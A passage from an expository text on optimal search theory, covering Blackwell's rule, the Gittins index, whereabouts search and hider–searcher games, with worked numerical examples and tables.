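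Hong proves that, under mild conditions, for any set of probabilities a planner might choose there is another set whose plan has a higher true chance of success at every moment. In the two-place example, the better probabilities lean further towards the place where the object is, so a planner who doesn't know where that is cannot use the result to improve the plan. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) answers a question Hong had left open, whether some plan maximises the true chance at every moment. The only such plan puts all the effort where the object is, so nobody can construct it without already knowing the object's location.

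The later paper also considers the practical problem of what to do when analysts disagree. Planners usually average the analysts' probabilities and then compute the best plan, as they did for Air France flight 447. Hong instead computes a plan for each analyst and averages the plans. Suppose one analyst, with a weight of 0.75, puts the probability that the object is in the first place at 0.99, and another, with a weight of 0.25, puts it at 0.17. With detection rates of 1 and a budget of 5, the two methods give these chances of success.

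| | Object in the first place | Object in the second place |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.957 | 0.843 |
| Average the plans | 0.982 | 0.623 |

Averaging the plans does better than averaging the probabilities if the confident analyst is right, and much worse if he is wrong. A planner who trusts the weights should average the probabilities, because under those weights the chance of success is 0.933, compared with 0.905 for averaging the plans.

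A wrong map matters less as the search goes on. Hong proves that if the budget is unlimited and enough effort would eventually find the object wherever it is, the true chance of success under the uniformly optimal plan approaches 1, provided that the map does not give the object's true location a probability of zero, in which case the plan never searches there. With two places and equal rates, the error causes a fixed delay. A planner who gives the true place a probability p below one half needs ln((1 − p)/p) more units of total effort than an even split would to reach the same chance of success. This is 0.85 units for p = 0.3 and 4.6 units for p = 0.01.

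## Which box to open next when the object lies at random

Koopman's searcher can spend 50 minutes in one place and 7 in another, but searchers often can't divide their effort so finely. An officer either opens a locker or leaves it shut, and half an X-ray is useless. The searcher then has to choose the order in which to make complete looks.

In one example, an object is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and a look in either takes one unit of time. A look in the correct box finds the object with probability 0.8 if that box is A and 0.4 if it is B. If the searcher could divide her effort freely, the rule of equal marginal returns would have her spend 0.71 units of time in A before starting on B, but she can only take whole looks, so she can't stop at that point.

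Step-by-step planning connects the two problems. In Koopman's plans, the best plan for a small budget is the first part of the best plan for a larger one. In *Search Theory: A Sequential Approach*, Dobbie (1963) worked out when a plan has this property and used it to find the best plan, which recovered nearly all the known results for divisible effort and for whole looks.

### Blackwell's rule

For whole looks, the best plan is Blackwell's rule of always opening the box with the largest p × q / t. Blackwell wrote the rule in an unpublished note in 1962, and Matula reported it in print in 1964. Hall (1976) credits Bellman, Black and Kadane with finding similar rules independently. Clarkson and colleagues add Norris and Bram, who needed the rule to find the searcher's best response in their games.

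In the example, A starts with an attractiveness of 0.4 and B with 0.2, so the searcher opens A. If she finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the object is in A to 0.167 and raises the probability that it is in B to 0.833. A's attractiveness is now 0.133 and B's is 0.333, so she opens B.

She can skip the rescaling in Bayes' rule, because it multiplies every box by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Seen from before the search, the mth look in a box has attractiveness

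p × (1 − q)^(m−1) × q / t.

For A this gives 0.4, 0.08, 0.016 and so on, and for B it gives 0.2, 0.12, 0.072, 0.043, 0.026, 0.0156 and so on. Sorting the two lists together from largest to smallest gives an order that starts A, B, B, A, B, B, B, A.

| Look | Box | Attractiveness, seen from the start | Chance that the search is still going on afterwards | Updated probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
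| 1 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 4 | A | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 5 | B | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.16 |

The searcher can therefore write out her whole list before she starts. Following it takes her 2.88 looks on average, 1.81 if the object is in A and 3.95 if it is in B. Opening the boxes alternately, starting with A, takes 3.25. She could instead start with A and from then on open whichever box is more likely to hold the object, ignoring how well she can search it. She would then open B four times before returning to A, and would take 2.93 looks on average, only 0.05 more than with the list.

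### Black's proof

Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, thought earlier authors had overcomplicated the problem by using dynamic programming, which solves a problem by working back from its later stages. His own proof is a drawing, which Lidbetter uses in his review.

Black warns against computing the expected time by multiplying the time at which each look ends by the chance of finding the object on that look, then adding the results. For a searcher who only ever opens A, this gives 0.625 looks, although her expected time is infinite because she has an even chance of never finding the object. Any list with a finite expected time must keep returning to every box that might hold the object.

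The graph of a search has time on the horizontal axis and the probability that she has found the object by then on the vertical axis. Each look moves the graph right by its length, t, and up by the probability that she finds the object on that look. The expected time spent on a look is its length times the probability that she still needs it. This is the area of a rectangle as wide as the look, reaching from the graph's height before the look up to 1. The areas of all the rectangles add up to the expected time to find the object.

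A sloping line across each rectangle, from the graph's height before the look to its height after it, cuts the rectangle into a triangle below and a trapezium above. The triangle's base is t and its height is p × (1 − q)^(m−1) × q, so its slope is the attractiveness of that look. Every list that returns to all the boxes forever contains the same triangles in a different order, so their total area is always the same (0.5 in the example) and only the area above the sloping lines can change.

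Putting the steepest triangles first makes the lines climb as fast as possible, which leaves the least area above them. Not every order of triangles is a possible search, because the searcher cannot take her third look in a box before her second. But sorting by slope always gives a possible search. The looks in a box all have the same length, and the chance of success shrinks by a factor of 1 − q each time, so each triangle is less steep than the one before and the looks stay in order.

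Swapping two neighbouring looks in a numerical example gives the same result. After looks in A and B have failed, the search is still going on with probability 0.4. If the searcher takes the next two looks in the order B, A, they add 0.4 + 0.28 = 0.68 to the expected time. In the order A, B they add 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, because the look in A is less likely to find the object. Clarkson and colleagues credit Ross with proving the converse of Blackwell's rule, that a list which ever departs from the order of attractiveness is not a best response.

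The best list is also the same whether she counts all, half or none of the look that finds the object. That look is always in the box that holds the object, so its average length is the same for every list.

### Ties and repeating patterns

When two boxes are equally attractive, she does equally well opening either one first, since triangles with equal slopes can swap places without changing the area. Lidbetter gives the example of two identical boxes with p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and t = 1. After a failed look in one box, the probability that the object is there falls to 1/3, so she should open the other. If that look fails too, the probabilities return to one half each and she can again open either one. Any list that opens both boxes in looks 1 and 2, both in looks 3 and 4, and so on is a best response, so there are infinitely many.

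Opening either box first takes 3.5 looks on average. If the searcher always opens the left box first, she needs 3 looks on average when the object is on the left and 4 when it is on the right. This difference doesn't matter when the object is placed at random, but how she breaks ties matters when a hider can anticipate it.

Black also studied the pattern of a long search by marking the logarithm of each look's attractiveness as a point on a line. The points for each box are evenly spaced, 1.61 apart for A and 0.51 for B, and the searcher takes them in order from highest to lowest. In the long run she therefore opens B about 3.15 times for each time she opens A, which gives A 24% of the looks, the same as its long-run share of divisible effort. Changing the initial probabilities shifts one set of points relative to the other but doesn't change the spacing, so it affects the early looks and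 not the long-run shares.

The order eventually repeats in a cycle if some number of looks in one box has the same chance of missing an object there as some number of looks in the other. Lidbetter's example has detection probabilities of 1/2 and 15/16. Four looks in the first box would miss an object there with probability 1/16, as would one look in the second, so after these five looks the probabilities of the object being in each box return to their starting values. For A and B, no power of 0.2 equals a power of 0.6, so the order never repeats exactly.

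### When one look is enough

If a look always finds the object when it is there, each box needs only one look, and the rule reduces to opening the boxes in decreasing order of p / t. A failed look removes a box and scales up the probabilities of the others by the same factor, so the order of the remaining boxes never changes.

The most likely place is not always the best place to search first. Suppose a lost passport is in a coat with probability 0.2 and in the garage with probability 0.8. The coat takes one minute to check and the garage takes ten. The ratio of probability to search time is 0.2 for the coat and 0.08 for the garage, so the searcher should start with the coat. The search then takes 9 minutes on average, compared with 10.2 if the searcher starts with the garage.

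Lidbetter traces this rule to an exercise in a 1957 book by the mathematician Richard Bellman, and notes that it is the same as Smith's 1956 rule for scheduling jobs on a machine. Smith wanted to order jobs of different lengths and importance so that the important ones do not wait long, and the best order is by importance divided by length, highest first. In the search problem, each box corresponds to a job, and the probability that the box holds the object corresponds to the job's importance.

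### A fixed budget

If all looks take the same time, Blackwell's order also gives the searcher the best chance of finding the object within any fixed number of looks, because its first n looks have the n largest detection probabilities. The order is therefore uniformly optimal, like Koopman's plan for divisible effort.

The choice is more complicated when some looks take longer than others. In *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, Kadane (1967) adapted a lemma that statisticians use to design tests with a limited risk of false alarm. Under the lemma, the outcomes that should count as evidence against a hypothesis are those with the highest ratio of their probability under the alternative to their probability under the hypothesis. Kadane replaced these two probabilities with a look's chance of detecting the object and the time it takes. His best plan includes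 every look whose ratio exceeds some threshold, which amounts to following Blackwell's order up to a certain point.

If time would run out partway through a look, following the list may not be the best plan. In the house with the hall and the study, the searcher's list begins with two looks in the hall, at 2 minutes each, and then one in the study, at 5 minutes. If she has 7 minutes, the two looks in the hall leave her 3, too few for the study. A third look in the hall brings her chance of success to 0.694. Searching the hall once and the study once takes exactly 7 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.71.

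Kadane notes that such cases resemble the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose the most valuable set of objects that fits in a bag. His theorem still limits the searcher's best chance of finding the object. It is at least 0.672, the chance from the part of the list that fits the budget, and at most 0.762, the chance she would have if three-fifths of a look in the study gave three-fifths of its benefit. The gap is small if each look is short compared with the budget.

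### Boxes as slot machines

The name "Gittins index" for attractiveness comes from a different problem. In a multi-armed bandit, a gambler faces several slot machines and plays one at a time. The machine she plays pays a reward and may change its state, while the others don't change. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor β slightly below 1. John Gittins proved that each machine has an index that depends on that machine alone, and that the gambler should always play the machine with the highest index. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, defines the index as the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that she can reach by choosing when to stop playing that machine.

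Kelly's comment on Gittins's 1979 paper pointed out that Blackwell's rule is a special case of the paper's result. The boxes can be treated as slot machines, each frozen while another is played, if we use the probabilities calculated before the search. A look in A then uses up the first item on A's list, 0.4, and leaves B's list of 0.2, 0.12, 0.072 unchanged, even though a failed look in A raises the current probability that the object is in B.

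Let the reward for a look be the chance that it finds the object, received when the look ends. The gambler's total is then the expected value of β^T, where T is the time of detection. When β is close to 1, β^T is approximately 1 − (1 − β)T, so maximizing the total means minimizing the expected detection time. Weber calculates that a job that takes time t and gives a reward r on completion has index r × β^t × (1 − β) / (1 − β^t). As β approaches 1, this index approaches r / t, which is the attractiveness of the box when r = p × q.

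Most bandit problems are harder than this search because a machine may turn out better than it looks. In Weber's example, a doctor chooses between a drug with 2 successes and 3 failures and another with 6 successes and 7 failures. If the doctor started with no information about either drug, their expected success rates are now 0.429 and 0.467. With β = 0.9 the indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the doctor should try the first drug despite its lower expected rate, because more remains to be learned about it. In a search, a failed look can only make that box less promising, so the best ratio comes from stopping after a single look, and the index needs no allowance for what the searcher might learn.

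The general definition is useful when later looks in a box are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Suppose the object is in a cellar with probability 0.6 and otherwise in a shed. The searcher needs an hour to clear the cellar stairs and another to search the cellar, while the shed takes 2 hours to search. Either search is sure to find the object if it is there. If she compares only the next look, the cellar scores 0 and the shed 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, so she starts with the shed and needs 3.2 hours on average. If she treats the cellar's two hours as a block, its index is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, so she starts there and needs 2.8 hours on average.

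### Where the rule needs help

Kadane's 1967 theorem extends Blackwell's rule to searches in which both the chance of detection and the cost vary from one look to the next, provided that the ratio of chance to cost never rises within a box. Hall found conditions under which a similar rule stays optimal when the overlook probabilities are random.

The problem is harder when the searcher can also choose how to search each box. In an example from Clarkson's *Optimal Search in Discrete Locations* (2020), a fast look takes 1 unit of time and detects the object with probability 0.4, while a slow look takes 2.2 units and detects it with probability 0.8. The fast look has a higher detection probability per unit of time, 0.4 against about 0.36. But two fast looks, which take almost as long as one slow look, miss the object with probability 0.36, compared with 0.2 for the slow look. A searcher who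 is about to move to another box may therefore prefer the slow look.

In *Fast or Slow*, Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2020) identified conditions under which the searcher should use only one of the two modes in a box. Outside those conditions, the best choice depends on the hiding distribution and the properties of the other boxes, so a box no longer has its own index. Simple rules of thumb came close to the best plan in the paper's numerical tests.

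When moving between places takes time, finding the best search order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, as *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) recounts.

### Naming a box at the end

In a whereabouts search, a searcher with a fixed budget succeeds by either finding the object or naming the right box at the end. Kadane (1971), in *Optimal Whereabouts Search*, proved that the best plan never searches the box she will name if she doesn't find the object. If the object is in that box, she will succeed whether or not she looks there, so searching it wastes part of the budget.

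For each box, the searcher works out her chance of being right if she uses the whole budget on the other boxes, as she would in an ordinary search, and names that box if she doesn't find the object. She then chooses the plan with the highest chance. Kadane generalised a case from Tognetti's *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search* (1968). With n equally likely areas, equal detection probabilities and n looks, the searcher should leave one area unsearched. For three areas and q = 0.5, looking once in each area and then guessing gives a 0.67 probability of being right. Looking twice in one area and once in another, then guessing the third if the object isn't found, raises the probability to 0.75.

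With two looks to divide between boxes A and B, the ordinary plan opens each once. It finds the object with probability 0.6, and naming B if both looks fail raises the probability of being right about its location to 0.9. The best whereabouts plan opens A twice and names B if both looks fail. It finds the object with probability 0.48 but is right about its location with probability 0.98.

She doesn't always name the box that was most likely at the start. If the object is in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4, and she has a single look, she should open A and name B if she finds nothing. She is then right with probability 0.88, compared with 0.76 if she opens B and names A. B is a good box to name because it is hard to search.

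Pierce's case of 30 looks in three places extends an example by Stephen Pollock, in which the searcher has only one look and the aims diverge widely.

| Box she opens | Chance of finding the object | Chance of being right, with a guess | Average entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.1, easy to search | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Probability 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Probability 0.6, hard to search | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

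The searcher should open the most likely box if she wants to find the object, and the box with probability 0.3 if she wants to name the box that holds it. If she wants to learn the most on average, she should open the least likely box, where a look almost settles whether the object is there.

Nakai argues that neither kind of plan improves on the other, because they serve different purposes. He shows that the better choice depends on how much a correct guess is worth compared with a find. With two looks to divide between A and B, opening each once is better if a correct guess is worth less than 60% of a find, and opening A twice is better if it is worth more. A scout who only has to report an enemy's position may value a correct guess and a find equally.

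Kadane's method also works for an object that moves independently of the searcher. Stone and Kadane (1981) showed in *Optimal Whereabouts Search for a Moving Target* that the searcher can again solve a finite number of ordinary detection problems and choose the best solution.

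## Why an opponent makes the boxes equally attractive

In the last section's example, a look in the box that holds the object finds it with probability 0.8 if that box is A and 0.4 if it is B. If the searcher has time for only one look and nature is equally likely to have used either box, she opens A and succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Suppose instead that an opponent chooses the box and can predict which one she will open. If he expects her to open A, he hides in B, and she has no chance of finding him. She also has no chance if she anticipates this and opens B, because he foresees that and hides in A.

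### A single look

The searcher can protect herself by choosing a box at random. If she opens A with probability x, she finds a hider in A with probability 0.8x and a hider in B with probability 0.4(1 − x). A hider who knows x will hide in the box where her chance of success is smaller.

| Chance that she opens A | Chance of finding him in A | Chance of finding him in B | Chance she can count on |
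|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

As x falls from 1, her chance of finding him falls if he is in A and rises if he is in B, so the smaller of the two chances is greatest when they are equal. Setting 0.8x = 0.4(1 − x) gives x = 1/3. She should therefore open A one time in three, and she then finds him with probability 4/15 (about 0.267), whichever box he hides in.

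The hider's problem is similar. If he hides in A with probability y, she succeeds with probability 0.8y by opening A and 0.4(1 − y) by opening B, and she will choose the larger. He minimizes the larger by making the two equal, so y is also 1/3. Her chance is then 4/15 whichever box she opens. This is the value of the game, because she can guarantee herself 4/15 and he can prevent her from doing better.

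When the object is placed at random, the searcher does better than this unless the placement probabilities happen to match the opponent's. If the object is in A with probability 0.7, searching A succeeds with probability 0.56. The opponent's probabilities make the two boxes equally attractive, since p × q is 1/3 × 0.8 for A and 2/3 × 0.4 for B. He uses B twice as often because a search there is half as likely to find him.

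### Why she looks more often where looking works worse

Each player chooses probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the boxes. She opens B two times in three because that makes it no safer for him than A. If she opened the boxes equally often, she would find him with probability 0.4 in A but only 0.2 in B, and he would always hide in B. He uses A rarely enough that opening it is no better for her than opening B. Since she would do exactly as well against him by opening A every time, his being in B more often does not explain why she opens it more often.

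This raises an old objection to mixed strategies. If both boxes are equally good for the searcher, she has no reason to open A exactly one time in three. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (Bui, Lidbetter and Lin, 2023) describes the economist John Harsanyi's 1973 answer, which supposes that each player's payoffs vary slightly at random. On a given day, the searcher might have small private reasons for preferring one box, such as rain on the path to B, and she opens the box she prefers. The hider can't see her reasons, so her choice looks random to him. As the private reasons become smaller, the frequencies with which the players choose each box almost always approach those of the mixed strategies.

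A commander may also find it hard to defend a decision made by rolling a die, so Bui and colleagues look for good plans that need no randomising.

In the one-look game, either player can fix the probability of detection at 4/15, whatever the other does. Norris noticed the same thing in his game where the evader can change boxes after every look at no cost. Each look is then a new one-look game, so the search lasts 1/0.8 + 1/0.4 = 3.75 looks on average if either side uses its equilibrium probabilities. But a searcher who plays this way can't exploit a careless hider. If he always uses A, a searcher who knows this can find him with probability 0.8, while one who keeps to her equilibrium probabilities still finds him with probability only 4/15.

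### More boxes, and better ones

The argument extends to n boxes. The searcher opens box i with probability x_i, and she wants x_i × q_i to equal the same number, v, in every box. Then x_i = v/q_i, and since the probabilities add up to 1,

v = 1 / (1/q_1 + 1/q_2 + … + 1/q_n).

The same calculation for the hider gives the same probabilities, proportional to 1/q, and the same v. In the version Hohzaki describes, a look in the right box always succeeds, but finding the hider in box i earns the searcher a reward α_i. The formulas are the same with α in place of q, so both players use boxes with larger rewards less often. According to Hohzaki, von Neumann treated this game as a preliminary to his 1953 grid game.

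Both players sometimes use every box with a positive detection probability. If the searcher never opened a box, the hider would be safe there. If the hider never used it, the searcher would have no reason to open it, making it a safe place to hide.

The value of the game is the harmonic mean of the detection probabilities divided by the number of boxes. If the object is instead equally likely to be in each box, the searcher's chance of finding it is the largest detection probability divided by the number of boxes. The harmonic mean depends most on the smallest numbers, so one box with a low detection probability can greatly reduce the value. With nine boxes of q = 0.8 and one of q = 0.05, the searcher's chance is 0.08 against random placement and 0.032 against an opponent, who hides in that last box 64% of the time.

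A good box still helps her, but less than it does against nature, and in a different way. The table shows the effect of improving one of the two original boxes by 0.2.

| Detection probabilities in A and B | Chance when nature hides evenly | Chance against an opponent | How often she opens A against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| 1 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
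| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.343 | 0.429 |

Making looks in A perfect raises the value from 4/15 to 2/7, whichever box she opens. She also opens A less often, because fewer looks there are now enough to make it as dangerous to him as B, and she can use the rest in B. The same improvement in B would raise the value about four times as much. Against nature, improving A is better, because it raises her chance by 0.1, while improving B does nothing because she still wouldn't open B.

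### When looks differ in length and the search goes on

Most searchers can look more than once, and they care about time. The hider's one-look strategy extends naturally to looks of different lengths if he still makes all the boxes equally attractive. Attractiveness is p × q / t, so he hides in each box with probability proportional to t/q. This is the equalising hiding strategy. In the house with the hall and the study, t/q is 2.5 for the hall and 10 for the study, so the thief hides in the hall with probability one in five and in the study with probability four in five, as in the first section.

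Making the boxes equally attractive at the start is enough for the hider when a look always finds him if he is in the box, because the unopened boxes then stay equally attractive after a failed look. When a look can miss him, each failure lowers that box's attractiveness by an amount that depends on its q, and over many looks the hider can sometimes do slightly better with other probabilities.

A searcher has two boxes, a fast one that takes 1 minute to open and a slow one that takes 3, and she always finds the object when she opens the right box. If the object is equally likely to be in either box, she opens the fast box first and needs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 minutes on average. If she always did that against an opponent, he would hide in the slow box and she would need 4 minutes every time. His equalising strategy is to hide in the slow box with probability 3/4. Opening the fast box first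 then takes 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25 minutes on average, and opening the slow one first takes 3 + 1 × 0.25 = 3.25 minutes, so he can guarantee an average of 3.25 minutes whichever box she opens first.

The searcher can limit the hider to an average of 3.25 minutes, whichever box he chooses, by searching the slow box first with probability 3/4. A hider in the fast box is then found after 1 minute a quarter of the time and after 4 minutes otherwise. A hider in the slow box is found after 4 minutes a quarter of the time and after 3 minutes otherwise.

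Weber (2012) counts the time the searcher saves instead of the time she spends. Opening both boxes takes 4 minutes. If she starts with the right box, she saves the time needed to open the other, which is 3 minutes if the hider is in the fast box and 1 minute if he is in the slow one. If she starts with the wrong box, she saves nothing. This is the one-look game with prizes of 3 and 1 instead of detection probabilities. Each player chooses a box with probability inversely proportional to its prize, so the fast box gets 1/4 and the slow box 3/4, and the value of the game is 1/(1/3 + 1) = 0.75 minutes saved. The searcher usually starts with the slow box because a correct first guess there saves her only 1 minute.

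### Any number of boxes

With n boxes and certain detection, let T be the total time to open them all. The hider uses box i with probability t_i/T. To see why her order makes no difference, consider any two boxes, i and j. If she opens i before j, she avoids opening j whenever the object is in i, which saves her t_j with probability t_i/T. If she opens j before i, she saves t_i with probability t_j/T. The average saving is t_i × t_j / T either way. Adding up the savings over all pairs gives her expected time, which is also the value of the game:

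V = T − (1/T) × (sum of t_i × t_j over all pairs of boxes).

The searcher can keep the hider from making the expected search longer than this by arranging the boxes in a circle, choosing a starting box with probability proportional to its look time, and searching around the circle from there. With look times of 1, 2 and 3 minutes, the total is 6 and the products of the pairs add up to 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, so the value of the game is 6 − 11/6 ≈ 4.17 minutes.

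| Order in which she opens the boxes | Probability | Object in the 1-minute box | Object in the 2-minute box | Object in the 3-minute box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 |

If nature hides the object evenly, she opens the boxes from shortest to longest and needs only 3.33 minutes on average.

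Weber's searcher chooses her first box in the same way and then opens the rest in random order. If she starts with box i and the object is in another box, j, each remaining box has an even chance of coming before j, so the search takes (t_i + t_j + T)/2 on average. The average is the same if she starts with j and the object is in i. Any probabilities that make her indifferent among starting boxes therefore make the hider indifferent among hiding places, so both players can use the same probabilities.

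Lidbetter also writes the value as T/2 + (sum of t_i²)/(2T). If there are many boxes and each takes a small share of the total time, the value is close to half of T. If one box takes nearly all the time, the value is close to T. With boxes that take 1 and 99 minutes, the searcher needs 99.01 minutes on average against an opponent and 50.5 if nature hides the object evenly. Since no order of opening the boxes takes longer than T, randomising can never cut her worst case by more than half. If the boxes are identical, the value is (n + 1)/2 looks, the same as when nature hides the object evenly, because no box was better than another to begin with.

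### Several objects

Weber built his talk around Sod's law, the British saying that things go wrong in the worst possible way. In his version, someone who has mislaid several things must expect them to be wherever they will take longest to find. He was presenting results from Lidbetter's *Search games with multiple hidden objects* (2013), in which a searcher wants to find k objects hidden in more than k boxes, each with a known opening cost. She starts by opening a set of k boxes, chosen with probability proportional to the product of their costs. The hider uses the same probabilities to choose which k boxes hold the objects.

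Suppose two objects are hidden in different boxes, and the boxes take 1, 2 and 3 minutes to search. The hider chooses each pair of boxes with probability proportional to the product of their search times. The products are 2, 3 and 6, so the objects are in the two shortest boxes with probability 2/11 and in the two longest with probability 6/11. The searcher can skip the last box only if the first two hold both objects. Leaving the 3-minute box until last saves 3 minutes with probability 2/11, and leaving the 1-minute box until last saves 1 minute with probability 6/11. Either way she saves 6/11 of a minute on average, so she needs about 5.45 of the 6 minutes.

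The searcher can't do better against this hiding distribution by changing her order once she has found something, because the objects she hasn't found remain distributed over the unopened boxes according to the same rule. Weber also proved that the value stays the same if she can revise her order and the hider can move the remaining objects as the search proceeds. He conjectured that a searcher who must keep to a fixed order would do worse against a hider who can move the remaining objects.

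### What the hider is trying to maximise

The certain-detection game first appeared in research on databases. A program that looks for records meeting several conditions can test the conditions in any order, and it discards a record as soon as one test fails. In *Algorithms for Distributional and Adversarial Pipelined Filter Ordering Problems*, Condon, Deshpande and colleagues (2009) imagined an adversary who secretly decides which test a record will fail. The tests are then the boxes, the time each test takes is its look time, and the best ordering goes round the circle from a randomly chosen start. They acknowledged that such an adversary is hard to justify because real data are rarely the worst case, but the game gives a limit on how badly an ordering can do.

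They also varied what the adversary wants. He might care about the time she wastes in wrong boxes, or about the ratio of her total search time to the time she would have needed had she gone straight to the right box. For the boxes of 1 and 3 minutes, these aims give the following results.

| What the hider maximises | He hides in the slow box | She starts with the slow box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
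| Total time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.25 minutes |
| Time in wrong boxes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 minutes |
| Total time divided by the right box's time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

When only wasted time counts, he hides with the same probabilities as before, but she switches from usually starting with the slow box to usually starting with the fast one. As with Blackwell's rule, leaving out the look that finds the object doesn't affect her comparison of orders, so he needs the same probabilities to keep her indifferent. But it does affect his comparison of boxes. He used to gain 3 minutes by hiding in the slow box even if she opened it first. Now he gains nothing in that case, so she can open it first less often.

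The result is hard to use if the searcher isn't sure what her opponent wants. If she finds the object, on average, halfway through searching the right box, only half of the last look counts, so she should toss a coin to decide where to start. This problem doesn't arise when the object is placed at random, because there is no opponent.

Under the ratio, the searcher again has a fixed preference among boxes. In an example from Condon and colleagues, three boxes cost 2, 2 and 8. The searcher's only optimal strategy is to toss a coin for the order of the two boxes that cost 2 and always open the third box last. If the hider is in the third box, her total cost is 12, a ratio of 1.5. If he is in one of the other two, her total cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability, so the ratio averages 1.5. She can predictably leave the third box until last because the 4 units wasted on the other boxes are small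 relative to its cost of 8.

### Places of unequal value

The searcher also has clear preferences when her opponent values the places themselves differently. Suppose a guard can watch one of three rooms, whose contents are worth 10, 6 and 1. A thief enters one room and takes its contents unless the guard is there. The thief is the hider here, since he wants to choose a room she isn't watching.

If the guard always watches the most valuable room, the thief takes 6 from the second. If she watches the first room with probability g and the second otherwise, he expects 10(1 − g) from the first and 6g from the second. These are equal at g = 0.625, where he expects 3.75 from either. The third room would give him only 1 even unguarded, which is less than 3.75, so he never robs it and she never guards it.

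| Value of the room | Guard's probability | Thief's probability | What the thief expects there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The guard spends most of her time in the best room, but the thief tries the second-best room more often because he has to make her indifferent between the two. A correct guess saves her 10 in the best room and only 6 in the second-best.

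*Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches* (Creasey, 2022) gives the general solution for one searcher and any number of places. The hider gains r_i in place i, less a penalty p_i if the searcher is there too. If V is the value of the game to him, she goes to place i with probability (r_i − V)/p_i, or never if r_i is below V. He uses the places where r_i is above V, with probabilities proportional to 1/p_i. The one-look game is a special case in which r_i is 1 everywhere, because escape is worth the same in every box, and p_i is the detection probability. Differences in detection probability alone therefore never make the hider avoid a place, but differences in r_i can.

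V can be found by ranking the places by value and calculating a number for the best place alone, then for the best two, and so on. Each number is the sum of r_i/p_i over those places, minus 1, all divided by the sum of 1/p_i. V is the largest of these numbers. For the three rooms, where the penalty equals the value, they are 0, 3.75 and 1.58, so V is 3.75. Creasey, who writes navigation software for video games, wanted a method fast enough for a computer-controlled character to choose an unpredictable destination within milliseconds. He adapted an approach that Minoru Sakaguchi had devised for a related game. Creasey notes that in Sakaguchi's game the searcher loses an amount that depends on the place she chooses.

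In Creasey's own example, Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, Bob pays Alice her number in dollars, and if they match, she pays him 10 dollars. Neither should ever pick a number below 5. From 5 to 10, Alice spreads her choices fairly evenly, with probabilities falling from 0.19 to 0.14, while Bob's rise steeply from 0.04 to 0.28. An onlooker could tell from Bob's choices which numbers are valuable, but would be misled by Alice's, because she picks the lower of these numbers more often.

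The thief's probabilities depend only on the penalties. If the penalty for capture were 10 in every room, he would choose between the two best rooms with equal probability, and the guard would watch them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The thief's expected payoff would then be 3 instead of 3.75.

Adding guards can change which rooms are worth entering. With two guards in different rooms, and a thief who again gets nothing if caught, the guards cover the best room with probability 0.92 and the second-best with probability 0.87. The thief now expects only 0.79, so a room worth 1 is now worth entering. A guard watches that room with probability 0.21, and the thief chooses it 79% of the time.

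## Repeated looks at a hider who stays put

A guard who can watch one of three rooms has only three choices, and a searcher who is sure to find the thief when she opens the right box has only as many plans as there are orders of opening the boxes. In the house with the hall and the study, a look may miss the keys, so the searcher may have to return to the same room many times. The thief chose the room before she started and can't move the keys while she looks. Bram described this game for looks of equal length. Norris had analysed it for two boxes a few months earlier and warned that solving it with more boxes could take excessive computation.

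Against the equalising hiding strategy, which uses the study four times in five, the best search takes 11.07 minutes on average. The thief can raise this slightly, to 11.15 minutes, by using the study eight times in nine.

### Endless lists

With two boxes, there are four ways to choose the first two looks and more than a thousand ways to choose the first ten. Because a search can go on forever, no finite payoff table can include every possible list of looks. The searcher might therefore be able to get as close to the value of the game as she likes without having a strategy that reaches it.

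Bram treated the problem as geometry. Each list can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the searcher's expected time if the keys are in the hall and her expected time if they are in the study. Against the equalising thief, her best list that starts in the hall has the point (6.0, 12.3), and her best list that starts in the study has the point (10.0, 11.3). If she tosses a coin to choose between these lists, her expected times are at the midpoint, and other odds give the other points on the line between the two points. Her mixed strategies therefore fill in the area that the points span. She wants the point in that area whose larger coordinate is as small as possible. With n boxes, each point has n coordinates.

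Bram showed that the best point belongs to the area. It can't lie on the edge without being included, as the number 1 does for the numbers below 1. Suppose that the points of a series of lists get closer and closer to a point on the edge. Their expected times stay below some limit, so there is also a limit on how late the first look in the hall can come. Infinitely many of the lists must therefore make that look at the same position. Among those, infinitely many agree on the first look in the study, then on the second look in the hall, and so on. The positions they agree on make up a single list, and its point is the one on the edge. A further step extends the argument from single lists to mixtures.

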